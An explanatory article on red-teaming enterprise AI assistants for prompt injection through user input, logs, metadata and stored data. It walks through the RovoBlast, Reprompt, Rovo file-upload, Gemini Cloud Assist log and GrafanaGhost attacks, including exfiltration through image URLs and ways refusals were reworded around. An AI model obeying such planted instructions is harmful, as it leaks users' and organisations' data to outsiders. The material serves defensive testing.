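# Red-teaming enterprise AI integrations for prompt injection through user input, logs, metadata and back-end data

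## How outside text reaches an enterprise AI assistant

An AI integration is a product feature, assistant or agent in which a language model reads an organisation's data or acts in its systems. Examples include the chat assistant on a retailer's website and a tool that summarises an employee's inbox. The vendor, which makes and runs the AI product, usually shares responsibility for the integration with the deploying organisation, which switches the product on and connects it to its own data. *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a survey of incidents and research by the security firm Intrinsec, sorts these deployments by who runs them and what they can do. In some, a software supplier hosts the assistant and the customer controls little beyond settings and access. In others, the organisation runs its own chat application over its own documents. Either kind may also let the model take actions, such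 as sending an email or changing a support ticket.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instruction instead of, or in addition to, its assigned task. The term dates to 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as an attacker would. For an AI integration, that means finding out which outsiders can get text to the model and what that text can make the model do.

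### One stream of text

The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, and the user writes only part of it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, PowerPoint and other office software, is one example. Microsoft says that when an employee types a request in one of these apps, Copilot searches the emails, chats and documents the employee can access and adds relevant material to the request, a step Microsoft calls grounding. The enlarged prompt then goes to the model. According to Zenity Labs, a security research group, the finished prompt contains the user's request, the retrieved context and the developer's system instructions on how the assistant should behave.

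All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, explains how the software builds this sequence from a list of messages. Each message is labelled with a role, such as system, user or assistant, and special control tokens often show where it begins and who is speaking. Agents commonly have another role for tool output.

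Labels exist, but they are also tokens in the stream. The model learned during training what tends to follow them, and no separate mechanism stops it from acting on text behind the wrong label. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor enters database commands into a web page. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database engine never interprets it as an instruction. They have no equivalent way to separate the text in a language model, which only predicts the next token from the text so far. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

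Vendors train their models to rank sources. OpenAI, for instance, assigns every instruction an authority level in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and tells the model to use those levels to resolve conflicts. This makes the model less likely to obey planted text, but it still might. The Decoder reported that OpenAI calls deterministic guarantees against prompt injection "challenging" but expects rapid detection and countermeasures to reduce the real-world risk significantly.

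*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers some direct evidence of why the labels work so poorly. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the text was identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then applied them to an ordinary conversation in gpt-oss-20b, a model with published weights. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role with correct labels and 83% with no labels. They still scored 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as user text, so the style of the writing had outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion of this kind to 70%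 where they measured the most.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the assistant themselves. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in material the model reads while working, and someone else's request brings it into the prompt.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that a malicious user attacked the system directly. They put text that human visitors could not see on a web page, and found that it could steer Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, when the assistant read the page from the browser's sidebar. They also described attackers emailing the text to an assistant that processes incoming mail, or tricking a person into pasting it. The products they tested are no longer in use, but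 the attack still follows the same basic sequence, in which an attacker plants text, a user's request retrieves it and the model acts on it.

Sources define "prompt injection" differently, which can confuse comparisons between test results. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for instructions from someone other than the user or the AI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models, also includes a user's attempts to get round the developer's rules.

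The practical difference is whose permissions the attacker uses. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The candidate needs no account on the recruiter's system and never sees the assistant, because the recruiter, who has an account, makes the request.

### The four channels

A channel is a route by which text reaches the model. Four of them cover most enterprise integrations.

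| Channel | What it carries | Two everyday examples |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Text that someone types, pastes or submits for the integration to handle at once | A question in a support chat; an enquiry form that an assistant answers |
| Event logs | Records that software writes automatically about what happened | A web server's entry for each page request; a list of failed logins with the usernames people tried |
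| Metadata | Text that describes or labels another item | The author field of a document; the description that accompanies a proposed code change |
| Back-end data | Records that the organisation stores and the integration retrieves later | A customer's entry in a sales database; an email in an employee's mailbox |

Within each channel, the fields that matter to an attacker are the attacker-writable ones, meaning those whose content someone outside the organisation, or with low privileges in it, can choose. Chat boxes and mailboxes are obvious candidates. Logs can also carry an attacker's text, even though a machine writes them, because the machine often copies in whatever the visitor sent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* covers a case in which an instruction reached a Google assistant that way.

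The same text can reach an assistant through more than one channel. A complaint typed into a web form is user input if an assistant answers it on submission. It becomes back-end data if an employee's assistant later reads it from a customer database. This matters for testing because a filter on the public form may not run on the later retrieval, and the employee's assistant probably has far wider access than the visitor did. Some cases don't fit neatly into one category, such as the web links Intrinsec describes that open an assistant with the prompt already filled in. The text arrives as user input, but the user did not write it.

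*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested how often models follow text in such fields. Its 41 scenarios placed the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write, including code comments, configuration files, descriptions of code changes, and the "message" and "review" fields of business tools. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or roughly 3%. The attack success rate (the share of test runs in which the attack reached its stated goal) ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

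Dziemian and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants saw the full conversation before writing their text and knew the exact action they had to provoke, which real attackers seldom do. The figures also need care because participants spread their effort unevenly and the models date from 2025. Still, no model in the competition resisted every attempt.

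### From planted text to harm in five steps

For example, a heating-repair firm might take bookings through its website, and its office staff might use an AI assistant that can read the booking system.

1. An outsider books a repair and fills the "access notes" field with text that reads like an office instruction. It asks for other customers' door codes, placed inside the web address of an image.
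2. The booking system stores the note with the rest of the booking.
3. Next morning a dispatcher asks the assistant to summarise the day's jobs, and the assistant retrieves the bookings, including the note.
4. The model follows the note as well as the dispatcher's request.
5. The assistant can read every customer record the dispatcher can, so it finds the codes. It adds the image to its summary, the dispatcher's browser tries to load the picture, and the request carries the codes to the outsider's server.

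The dispatcher's question is the trigger, which can be any ordinary request or scheduled job that makes the model read the planted text. The assistant's authority is the data it can read, the actions it can take and the permissions it uses for both. The image request is the outbound path, which can be any way for information to leave through the integration, such as a link, a web visit or a written record.

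The theft fails if any one step is removed. If the form offers a list of choices ("key under mat", "ring bell") instead of free text, the outsider has nowhere to write the note. If the booking system discards the note, or the daily summary leaves that field out, the model never receives it. The theft also fails if the model treats the note as a customer's remark and ignores it, if the assistant has no access to door codes, or if the chat window blocks images from outside addresses. Most of these barriers are ordinary software rules that work the same way every time. The exception is the model's handling of the note, which is where the probabilities from the competition apply.

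Blocking the image at the last step keeps the door codes inside the firm, but the model may still give the dispatcher a false summary. Because breaking the chain stops a particular harm, a tester has to say which harm they are testing for.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack as needing a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). OpenAI warns that filters that try to classify incoming text as malicious do not usually catch well-developed attacks, and recommends limiting what a manipulated agent can do. David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

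Microsoft states that Copilot reaches only data the signed-in user is allowed to see, which limits the damage. This protects one employee's files from another employee's questions. It does much less against text that an outsider emails to the employee, because the check applies to the person asking, not to whoever wrote the text. Copilot's reach can also be wide by default. For customers with an add-on licence, Microsoft switches on a setting that lets Copilot draw on emails, files, chats and meetings.

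### Agents and the Model Context Protocol

An integration has more authority when it is an agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that takes in information from its environment, keeps track of earlier turns, plans a series of actions and uses tools to change that environment. At the heating firm, an agent might reschedule visits or issue refunds, whereas an assistant would only summarise.

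Many agents connect to outside tools and data sources through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program called an MCP server offers the agent a set of tools, each with a written description of its purpose. An organisation can thus connect one agent to its error tracker, code repository and customer database without building each link from scratch.

MCP exposes an assistant to prompt injection through tool results and tool descriptions, both of which enter the model's prompt. Because the results enter the prompt, an attacker who can write to any field behind a connected server may be able to inject instructions through it. Chu warns that a malicious server, which the agent cannot tell from a legitimate one, can hide instructions in its tool descriptions and use them to extract data. Of the four channels, the descriptions are metadata, while the results may carry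 logs, metadata or back-end data.

### What a test of the chat window misses

A tester who types hostile requests into a chat window tests only one channel, with one user's access. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, suggest that this can leave out a lot. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a success rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find such attacks, wrote both kinds. The two sets of scenarios differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of the route alone. TechRepublic points out that these rates are not the odds of a breach in a working product.

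Robustness scores also depend on which attacks are tested. In the system card, the same model scored a perfect 1.000 against known attacks through connectors, the links between an assistant and services such as email. An attacker that searches for new wording is a harder test. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

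Results also vary with the model's setting. VentureBeat, drawing on the February 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reported no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Newer models may well do better. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the heating firm could not learn from a vendor's score that its access notes are open to the public or that its assistant can read door codes.

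Red-teaming the integration fills that gap. Testers list what each integration reads, then trace text along the route an outsider would use. Their first test is often a canary, a harmless, unique marker or instruction that shows whether text reaches the model and changes its behavior. At the heating firm, a tester would book a repair through the public website, leave a note asking for an unusual but harmless word in any summary, then have a dispatcher ask the assistant for the day's jobs.

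## Atlassian Rovo, Microsoft Copilot and a shopping assistant: instructions in user input

Assistants often accept prompts through routes other than the chat box, and the person who submits a prompt may not have written it. User input can therefore be harder to test than it looks, even though it goes straight to the model, unlike the heating firm's stored booking notes. Researchers have put instructions into commercial assistants through a link, an uploaded document and a shop's search field.

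### RovoBlast, a link that filled in the prompt

Atlassian's AI assistant, Rovo, can search the tickets that teams use to track tasks in Jira and the documents they share in Confluence, both Atlassian products. Rovo copied the value of a URL parameter, rovoChatPrompt, into its chat, so anyone could write a link that opened Rovo with a prompt already in place.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), by the research team of a data-security company, describes how an attacker could misuse this feature with a single click from the victim:

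1. The attacker writes a prompt into a Rovo link and sends the link to an employee.
2. The employee, already signed in to Atlassian, clicks on it. The address is a genuine Atlassian one.
3. Rovo opens and runs the prompt without a warning or a request for confirmation.
4. Rovo searches the material that the employee has permission to read.
5. Following the same prompt, Rovo sends what it found to a server the attacker controls.

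Varonis found that if the link left out the organisation's identifier, Atlassian redirected the employee to their default organisation. The attacker therefore did not need to know where the employee worked, and could probably have used one link against many companies.

loacker, in *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, states that Rovo treated the text in the link as a genuine question from the user. (The name is a researcher's username on Bugcrowd, a platform through which companies receive reports of flaws from outsiders.) This makes the attack different from text hidden in a web page, where the model has to mistake someone else's material for an instruction. Here the text arrives where instructions are supposed to be. Training a model to trust the user above retrieved documents does little good if the software presents the attacker's words as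 the user's. The software would have to keep track of where the prompt came from, and Varonis found no label in Rovo to show that a link had supplied it.

To find out how much authority the attacker gained, Varonis asked Rovo to list its data sources. The answer included Jira, Confluence, the code repository Bitbucket, Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, relational databases, uploaded files, web pages and archives. Atlassian also offers connectors to more than 50 platforms. Models can be wrong about their own data sources, so a tester should compare Rovo's answer with the administrator's settings, which show what the company has connected.

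The Hacker News (2026) reports that Rovo follows the permissions set in Atlassian's products and in the connected apps, so the attack exposed only what the person who clicked could read. That might be a few projects for a new employee, but it could be most of the company's important data for an administrator or a finance director with several connectors switched on.

Varonis and loacker describe different ways to get data out of Rovo, and loacker's is better documented. Varonis singles out ResearchAgent, a built-in tool that searches the open web and browses from site to site without further input from the user. Such a tool can leak internal data in the addresses it visits. Varonis bases this argument largely on the abilities that Rovo listed for the tool. In the proof on Bugcrowd, loacker instead told Rovo to load an image from the attacker's server, much as in the heating-firm example,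 and took a private API key (a password for software) from a Confluence page. loacker also demonstrated the technique on Jira and on data that Rovo reached through SharePoint and Outlook connectors.

The accounts also differ on how difficult the Rovo attack was. Varonis writes that it needed no jailbreak, while the Bugcrowd report mentions wording chosen to get past the model's guardrails.

According to the Bugcrowd timeline, loacker reported the flaw on 4 November 2025. On 6 January 2026 the report received a P2 rating, the second-highest on Bugcrowd's scale, and a $6,000 bounty. Atlassian deployed a fix on its own servers on 8 July 2026, eight months after the report, and loacker confirmed that the links no longer ran their prompts. In its one-line summary in the public record, Atlassian calls the flaw an information disclosure vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover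 RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that Varonis published its account on 7 August, after a talk at the hacking conference DEF CON.

As of 8 August, The Hacker News had found no CVE identifier (the catalogue number security teams use to track a flaw). Neither Varonis nor loacker reports that anyone used the technique against a real organisation, though someone may have. Varonis sells data-security products, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the bounty and the fix are good evidence that the flaw was real.

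### Reprompt, the same pattern in Microsoft Copilot

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), published in January, had already described an attack of this kind on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for individual users. Copilot Personal also accepted a prompt through a link parameter, and when the page loaded, it ran the prompt as if the user had typed it and pressed enter. The attacker needed no password because the prompt ran in the user's existing session. Varonis credits earlier work on the same kind of parameter to the security firms Tenable, for ChatGPT, and LayerX, for Perplexity.

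According to Varonis, an attacker could ask Copilot about personal information, such as the user's home, holiday plans and the files opened that day. Varonis also describes taking a summary of the user's last conversation. Copilot had safeguards against leaking such data to outside addresses, but the researchers found a way around them.

After the first prompt, Copilot could fetch further instructions from the attacker's server, which based each new question on the previous answer. This could continue after the user had closed the chat. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed what the attacker intended to take, because most of the questions were not in it. A test record with only the opening prompt would also omit those questions, so the outbound requests and the replies to them belong in it too.

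Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Varonis states that Reprompt did not affect enterprise customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot. A company that read about the attack that month could reasonably have concluded that its assistant was safe from this flaw.

In a June update, Varonis announced SearchLeak, a similar chain in one of Microsoft's business products, Copilot Enterprise Search, that also began with a prompt in a link. The assistant had no direct access to the internet, but Varonis explains that the data still got out through trusted services and the behaviour of the user's browser. A vendor's statement that a flaw does not affect a product therefore covers only that flaw, and the deploying organisation still has to find out whether its own version of the assistant accepts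 prompts from links.

### An uploaded document in Rovo

The RovoBlast fix stopped links from running prompts, but text can also reach Rovo in other ways. On 5 August 2026, four weeks after the fix, another security firm, PromptArmor, described a separate attack on Rovo in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*. In this attack, the instruction is in a document that the employee uploads.

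In the example, an employee uploads a guide to managing a backlog of work, which they might have found online, and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo also follows instructions hidden in the guide. It searches Jira and Confluence, adds some of the contents to a web address belonging to the attacker and opens that address. The attacker then reads the tickets and documents in the server's log of visits. If the employee returns to the chat later, they see suggested updates to their tickets and no trace of the theft.

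This text is indirect prompt injection, even though the file arrives through user input, because unlike the RovoBlast prompt, it does not replace the user's own prompt. PromptArmor says the same attack could start from other material Rovo reads, such as support tickets or data from connectors, but its worked example uses an upload.

PromptArmor traces the leak to the tool that Rovo uses to open web addresses. Nothing stopped the tool from opening an address that the agent had composed itself, with company data inside. Atlassian lets administrators switch off web search for the whole organisation, but PromptArmor reports that the attack still worked with web search off, because the setting did not remove the tool for opening pages. This result comes from PromptArmor alone, and The Hacker News does not treat it as independently reproduced. PromptArmor also notes that Rovo displays images from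 web addresses in its answers, which could be another way for data to leak, though it did not demonstrate a complete attack on Rovo using images.

PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click", but in its own example the employee has to upload the poisoned file and make a request. The Hacker News interprets the term more narrowly, to mean that Rovo sends the data out without asking anyone to approve that step. The difference affects a tester's estimate of how likely the attack is, because getting an employee to upload a particular file is harder than submitting text in a support ticket.

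It is unclear whether the flaw has been fixed. PromptArmor reported it to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, received a case number two days later and followed up on 4 June and 29 July. It said it had received no further reply and that Rovo was still vulnerable when it published. The Hacker News could not establish whether the July fix for links had changed anything for documents, and found no update to PromptArmor's report as of 8 August. Organisations that use Rovo should assume the flaw is still exploitable until their own tests show otherwise.

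In *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, posted on Atlassian Community no later than April 2026, a user with the title of Community Champion answers "No", writing that Rovo treats malicious text in files as data and that user content cannot override system instructions. The post is not an official Atlassian statement, and PromptArmor's example contradicts it. The user also cites Atlassian's guidance that AI features cannot bypass a product's permissions, but Rovo, like Copilot, checks the permissions of the employee using it, not those of whoever wrote the document.

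Atlassian also publishes a white paper on Rovo's security for customers' security and compliance staff, some of whom may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read it. A tester can use such documents to learn how the vendor intends the product to work, and can upload a file containing a canary to see how it behaves.

### A search field with a weaker filter

An app can also filter the same text differently depending on which field the user types it into. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes Rein Security's test of a shopping assistant in a retailer's app. The app's main chat had a filter that tried to classify the intent of each message. The researchers identified the search field, which had weaker filtering, as the main place to inject instructions. Text entered there could bypass the chat's classifier.

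This mistake is easy to make because shops had search fields long before they had AI assistants, and the people who maintain search may not think of it as a way to prompt a model. But once search results pass through the assistant, any query could act as an instruction. A team that tested only the chat would have measured the stronger filter accurately but overstated how well the whole app was protected.

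Rein Security also described a five-stage chain that began with the product comparison feature. The researchers used that feature to make the assistant retrieve attacker-controlled outside content. So the app had at least two entry points besides the chat, one for typed text and one for outside content.

The researchers ran the app in an emulator, a simulated Android phone, with tools that can intercept and alter the traffic between an app and its server. This setup reveals which features send text to the server, including ones that don't look like a chat. Rein Security said that it modified no production systems and accessed no user data outside its own session, so the test did not show that an attacker could read other shoppers' records. This account relies solely on Rein Security's report, which does not name the retailer, so outsiders cannot check it or find out whether the retailer has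 fixed the problem.

### Listing every way into the prompt

A test plan for user input should start by listing every entry point that feeds into a prompt, including the chat box and anything that can fill it, bypass it or add to it.

| Entry point | Who may have written the text | What to find out first |
|---|---|---|
| Chat box | The user, or someone whose text the user pasted | Which filters run before the model sees it |
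| Link with a prompt in it | Anyone who can send the user a link | Whether the prompt runs at once or waits for the user to send it |
| Search field | The user, or the sender of a link to a search | Whether the text reaches the same model as the chat, and through which filters |
| Uploaded file | Whoever created or last edited the file | Whether the model receives text that a person would not see |
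| Suggested question | The developer, or a model that has read someone else's document | Whether outside text can appear in the suggestion |

Suggested questions are buttons that offer a ready-made prompt, such as "Summarise this page". None of these reports describes an attack through one, but they belong on the list because, as with the links, the user submits words that someone else chose. A fixed list written by the developer carries little risk. If the product builds a suggestion from a document's title, an outsider's text could enter the prompt as user input.

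A tester can look for link parameters in the vendor's documentation, but should also use the product as an ordinary employee would and note which actions send text to the assistant. The tester then gives each entry point its own canary. To test a link, the tester writes the canary into the link's prompt and opens the link in a test account. If the canary takes effect without further action, the link can run prompts. If the text only fills the prompt box, the risk is lower, though a hurried employee may still press send. Varonis advises Copilot users to read any pre-filled prompt before running it, which is sensible but hard to rely on when the prompt is long and the link seems to come from a colleague.

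A working entry point does not prove that data can leave, so testers need to check the outbound paths separately. Varonis divides these attacks into three stages, "Enter, Evade, Escape", building on developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The division is useful because a fix at one stage is little evidence that the others are secure. Rovo's link parameter and its tool for opening web addresses were separate problems, so testing the first could not have shown whether Atlassian had dealt with the second.

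For the outbound test, the tester can place a made-up record in the test account and ask the assistant to include it in a request to a server the organisation owns. If the server receives the record, the assistant can be used to send data out. The test should cover images as well as web visits, and the tester should repeat it with settings such as web search on and off, because a setting may control more than its name suggests.

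Testers also need to repeat these tests after the vendor announces a fix. Atlassian repaired the link flaw on its own servers, so customers had no patch to install or new version to check for. Varonis recommends periodic tests with planted prompts as one way to limit the damage if a malicious prompt gets in. It also advises customers to disconnect unused integrations, block Rovo's access to legal, HR and finance material, and disable browsing agents that staff do not need.

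A red team should also test whether switching off the assistant works. Rovo is on by default in Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans, and Varonis warns that customers cannot fully uninstall it. Administrators can block it for individual apps, but The Hacker News reports that, according to Atlassian's documentation, Rovo's chat and search stay available on a site with several Jira apps as long as any of them still has Rovo enabled. An administrator who has blocked Rovo in one app should open the test link again and check whether the canary still appears.

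## Google Gemini Cloud Assist: instructions carried in a web request log

RovoBlast and Reprompt worked only if the victim clicked a link. An attacker who plants instructions in a log does not have to contact anyone, because one request to an organisation's website can leave text in the log for an engineer's AI assistant to read later. Liv Matan, a researcher at the security firm Tenable, demonstrated this against Gemini Cloud Assist, which answers questions about the systems a customer runs on Google Cloud.

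### What a visitor can write in a log

When a browser requests a page, it also sends lines of text called HTTP headers. One of them, the User-Agent header, normally gives the name and version of the browser and the operating system. The visitor's software writes this header and the server cannot verify it, so anyone with a common command-line tool can replace the browser's name with a sentence of their own.

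Servers usually log the User-Agent header as received because engineers want a record of what arrived. If a page fails only in one old browser, they may spot the pattern in that field. After a break-in, investigators may recognise an attacker's tool from the name it sent. Cleaning up the field on arrival would destroy some of that evidence.

Other parts of a typical web log are just as open to outsiders.

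| Part of the log entry | Who decides its content | Room for an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Time, response code and response size | The server | None |
| Visitor's network address | Normally the network, but some servers copy it from a header the visitor can forge | None, unless the server copies it from a header |
| Requested address, including any parameters | The visitor | Yes |
| Referer header, which names the page the visitor came from | The visitor | Yes |
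| User-Agent header | The visitor | Yes |

### From the header to Gemini's summary

Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes how the researchers attacked a mock victim that they had set up on Google Cloud:

1. The attacker sends a web request to the victim's Cloud Function, a small program that Google runs when a request arrives. The User-Agent header contains an instruction. The attacker needs no account.
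2. The header flows into Cloud Logging, Google's log service, with the rest of the request.
3. An engineer finds the entry in Google's Log Explorer and presses a button labelled "Explain this log entry".
4. Cloud Assist puts the raw text of the entry into Gemini's prompt.
5. Gemini follows the instruction and adds the attacker's message and link to its summary.
6. The engineer clicks the link and enters a password on the attacker's page.

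The research started from the fourth step. Tenable had noticed that Gemini used the raw logs as well as their metadata, and wondered what would happen if an outsider had written part of the log text.

The researchers began the header with punctuation that appeared to close the User-Agent field and the record around it, so that Gemini would read the rest as an instruction instead of part of the entry. Ordinary log software can mark such punctuation as content so that it does not end the field, but a language model has no equivalent step.

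The engineer was unlikely to notice the planted text, because Cloud Assist shortened the prompt on screen and showed the text only if the engineer opened a section called "Additional prompt details". A link in the summary would also be easy to trust, because the summary came from Google's assistant in reply to a question about the engineer's own system.

According to Tenable, a general question could also trigger the attack without the engineer selecting the poisoned entry. For example, the engineer might ask why an app failed for some users, and Gemini might search the logs to answer. This gives the attacker more chances, but each one is less certain because a busy service may log thousands of requests an hour and Gemini would have to retrieve the right one. An attacker could probably improve the odds by repeating the request or by causing an error that someone would want to investigate.

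Tenable showed that the attack could work, but did not report how often each question retrieved the planted entry or how often Gemini then followed its instructions. Other researchers have measured attack success rates for instructions hidden in logs.

### What Tenable expected to be possible

The demonstration produced a deceptive link in a summary, which is a fairly modest result. Tenable's formal advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, rates the risk as medium. It also warns of much more than was demonstrated: attackers might carry out unauthorised actions or gain elevated access through the services connected to Gemini.

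The warning is based on the access Cloud Assist had. It could use the Cloud Asset API, which looks up an organisation's Google Cloud resources, as well as interfaces for monitoring data and recommendations. In Tenable's main scenario, the attacker plants an instruction for Gemini to list all publicly accessible assets or look for mistakes in permission settings. Gemini then builds a link whose address contains the results. If the engineer clicks it, the results are sent to the attacker's server.

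Tenable writes that this "should be possible" because Gemini had permission to query assets, but does not describe carrying it out. For the theft to succeed, Gemini would have to follow an instruction in a log entry to call another service, copy the results into the link correctly and get the engineer to click it. Gemini needs permission to make the query, but having that permission is little evidence of how readily it would make the query for an attacker.

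In Tenable's work on a different Gemini feature, Gemini refused a planted prompt that plainly asked it to send a user's saved information to an outside website. The researchers then studied the "Show thinking" display, which revealed how Gemini called its browsing tool, and reworded the prompt to imitate that format. This version worked, and their server received the mock victim's data. The model's first refusal was therefore not a reliable barrier, but getting past it took extra research. The same could be true of asset queries in Cloud Assist. A test report should list those queries as untested, separately from the link that Tenable did produce.

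### One message for many public services

Tenable names ten Google Cloud services that could carry such a header, including web applications, load balancers and file storage. The attacker must be able to reach the service over the network but does not need permission to use it. A rejected request may still put text in the log, so an organisation that requires a login everywhere could still be exposed.

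Attackers could also "spray" the same request across every public Google Cloud service they can find, without knowing who owns each service or whether its engineers use Cloud Assist. They would not need to tailor the request, since Gemini would look up each organisation's details itself. Tenable raised this as a possibility and did not try it on real customers.

Most of the messages would achieve nothing, because many organisations will not have Cloud Assist switched on and engineers never look at most log entries. But requests take little effort to send, and each message remains available for as long as the organisation keeps that log. An attacker could therefore reach small companies they would never bother to target individually. Defenders could catch crude attempts by searching the User-Agent field for full sentences, but an attacker can vary the wording or use another field.

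Liv Matan recommended this kind of monitoring when he presented the flaw at a conference in July 2025. The abstract of his talk, *Read Between The Logs* (2025), also mentions that he examined Azure Copilot, Microsoft's equivalent assistant, and that it did not yet seem "mature enough" to be susceptible. He appears to mean that it could not do enough with logs, not that Microsoft had defended it well. If so, a new feature could make it vulnerable even if no one weakened a safeguard.

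### Google's repair

Google acted much faster than Atlassian did on Rovo. Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024, and Google acknowledged it that day and confirmed it on 2 January 2025. Google awarded a bounty on 6 February, was rolling out a fix by 25 February and declared the problem solved on 5 March, 76 days after the report. Tenable released its advisory on 19 March and published its fuller account, along with two other Gemini flaws, on 30 September.

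The other two flaws put personal data at risk. In one, a malicious website added searches to a visitor's Chrome history, which Gemini read to personalise its answers. In the other, Gemini's browsing tool sent saved information to Tenable's server. Google made a different change in each case.

| Feature | Google's change | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Assist's log summaries | Links no longer work as links; the address appears as plain text | The deceptive link, and the theft of data through a click on it |
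| Search personalisation | Google rolled back the vulnerable model and hardened the feature | The model's tendency to follow planted searches |
| Browsing tool | Google prevents data from leaving through the tool during indirect prompt injection | The outbound path |

For Cloud Assist, the change affects only the last step of the attack. An engineer can now see where a link leads and has to copy the address to visit it. An outsider can still write to the header, and Tenable reports no change to how the header enters the log or how the log enters the prompt. Planted text might still make Gemini misreport events, for example by describing a series of break-in attempts as a routine check.

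The change also blocks only one way to leak data. The browsing flaw leaked data through a request that the tool made itself, so nothing had to appear on screen. An assistant that reads logs and can also open web pages would need protection against both kinds of leak. Agents that act on error reports or blocked requests may also do damage without showing anyone a link.

The advisory describes Cloud Assist as it was in March 2025, and Google may have changed it a lot since. A team that uses it can check whether the advisory still applies by sending a request to its own test service with a canary in the User-Agent header, then asking Cloud Assist to explain the log entry. The Referer header and the requested URL need their own canaries because Cloud Assist may treat them differently.

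### GrafanaGhost and the argument over user action

Grafana is open-source software that displays data from many systems on dashboards. It can hold financial figures and customer records as well as technical logs. In April 2026, Noma Security announced GrafanaGhost, an attack on Grafana's AI assistant that could send such data to an outsider.

SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* describes a version of the attack that begins when a user interacts with a log entry. The assistant then reads a hidden instruction to display an image from the attacker's server, and the image's address carries the victim's data to that server. Tenable's demonstration instead required the engineer to click a link.

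Noma had to get past two protections. The model at first refused the instruction, but a particular keyword led it to treat the text as legitimate. Grafana also used a function that checked image addresses and blocked those from outside websites. Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection* explains that Noma used an address without "https:" at the start. Grafana's check wrongly classified it as a location on its own site, while the browser treated it as an outside server. A tester could find this ordinary programming error without involving the model.

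Accounts differ on where the attacker put the instruction. CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* describes a specially written web address whose parameters exploit the way Grafana handles logs. A summary on daily.dev, a news site for developers, places the instruction on web pages the attacker controls. Grafana Labs refers to instructions "contained in logs". A security team would need to test both logs and external web pages.

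Noma and Grafana Labs disagree mainly about how much the victim had to do. Noma claimed "automatic data exfiltration with zero user interaction". Joe McManus, Grafana Labs' chief information security officer, told CyberScoop that the attack could succeed only if someone repeatedly told the assistant to obey the planted text, despite its warnings that the text was malicious. According to daily.dev, Noma answered that the attack took fewer than two steps and gave the user no visible warning. A month later, the show notes for The CyberWire's *Ghosted by Grafana* (2026), a podcast interview with Noma's Sasi Levi, still described the attack as requiring no user interaction.

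This is partly a disagreement about words, as it was with PromptArmor's "zero-click" attack on Rovo. "Fewer than two steps" allows one step, and SecurityWeek's account includes a user working with a log entry. Noma seems to count only actions that the user would find unusual. This is a reasonable way to judge the danger, since engineers read logs all day, but "zero user interaction" is a misleading name for it.

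The two companies contradict each other on whether the assistant warned the user. They may have seen different behaviour, because a model can respond differently from one run to the next. Each also has a commercial interest in its own version. The outside experts quoted in the press discuss how serious the attack is, but none describes reproducing it. Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust told SecurityWeek that the risk depends on whether a customer has enabled the AI features, how outside data enters Grafana and whether the network restricts outgoing traffic.

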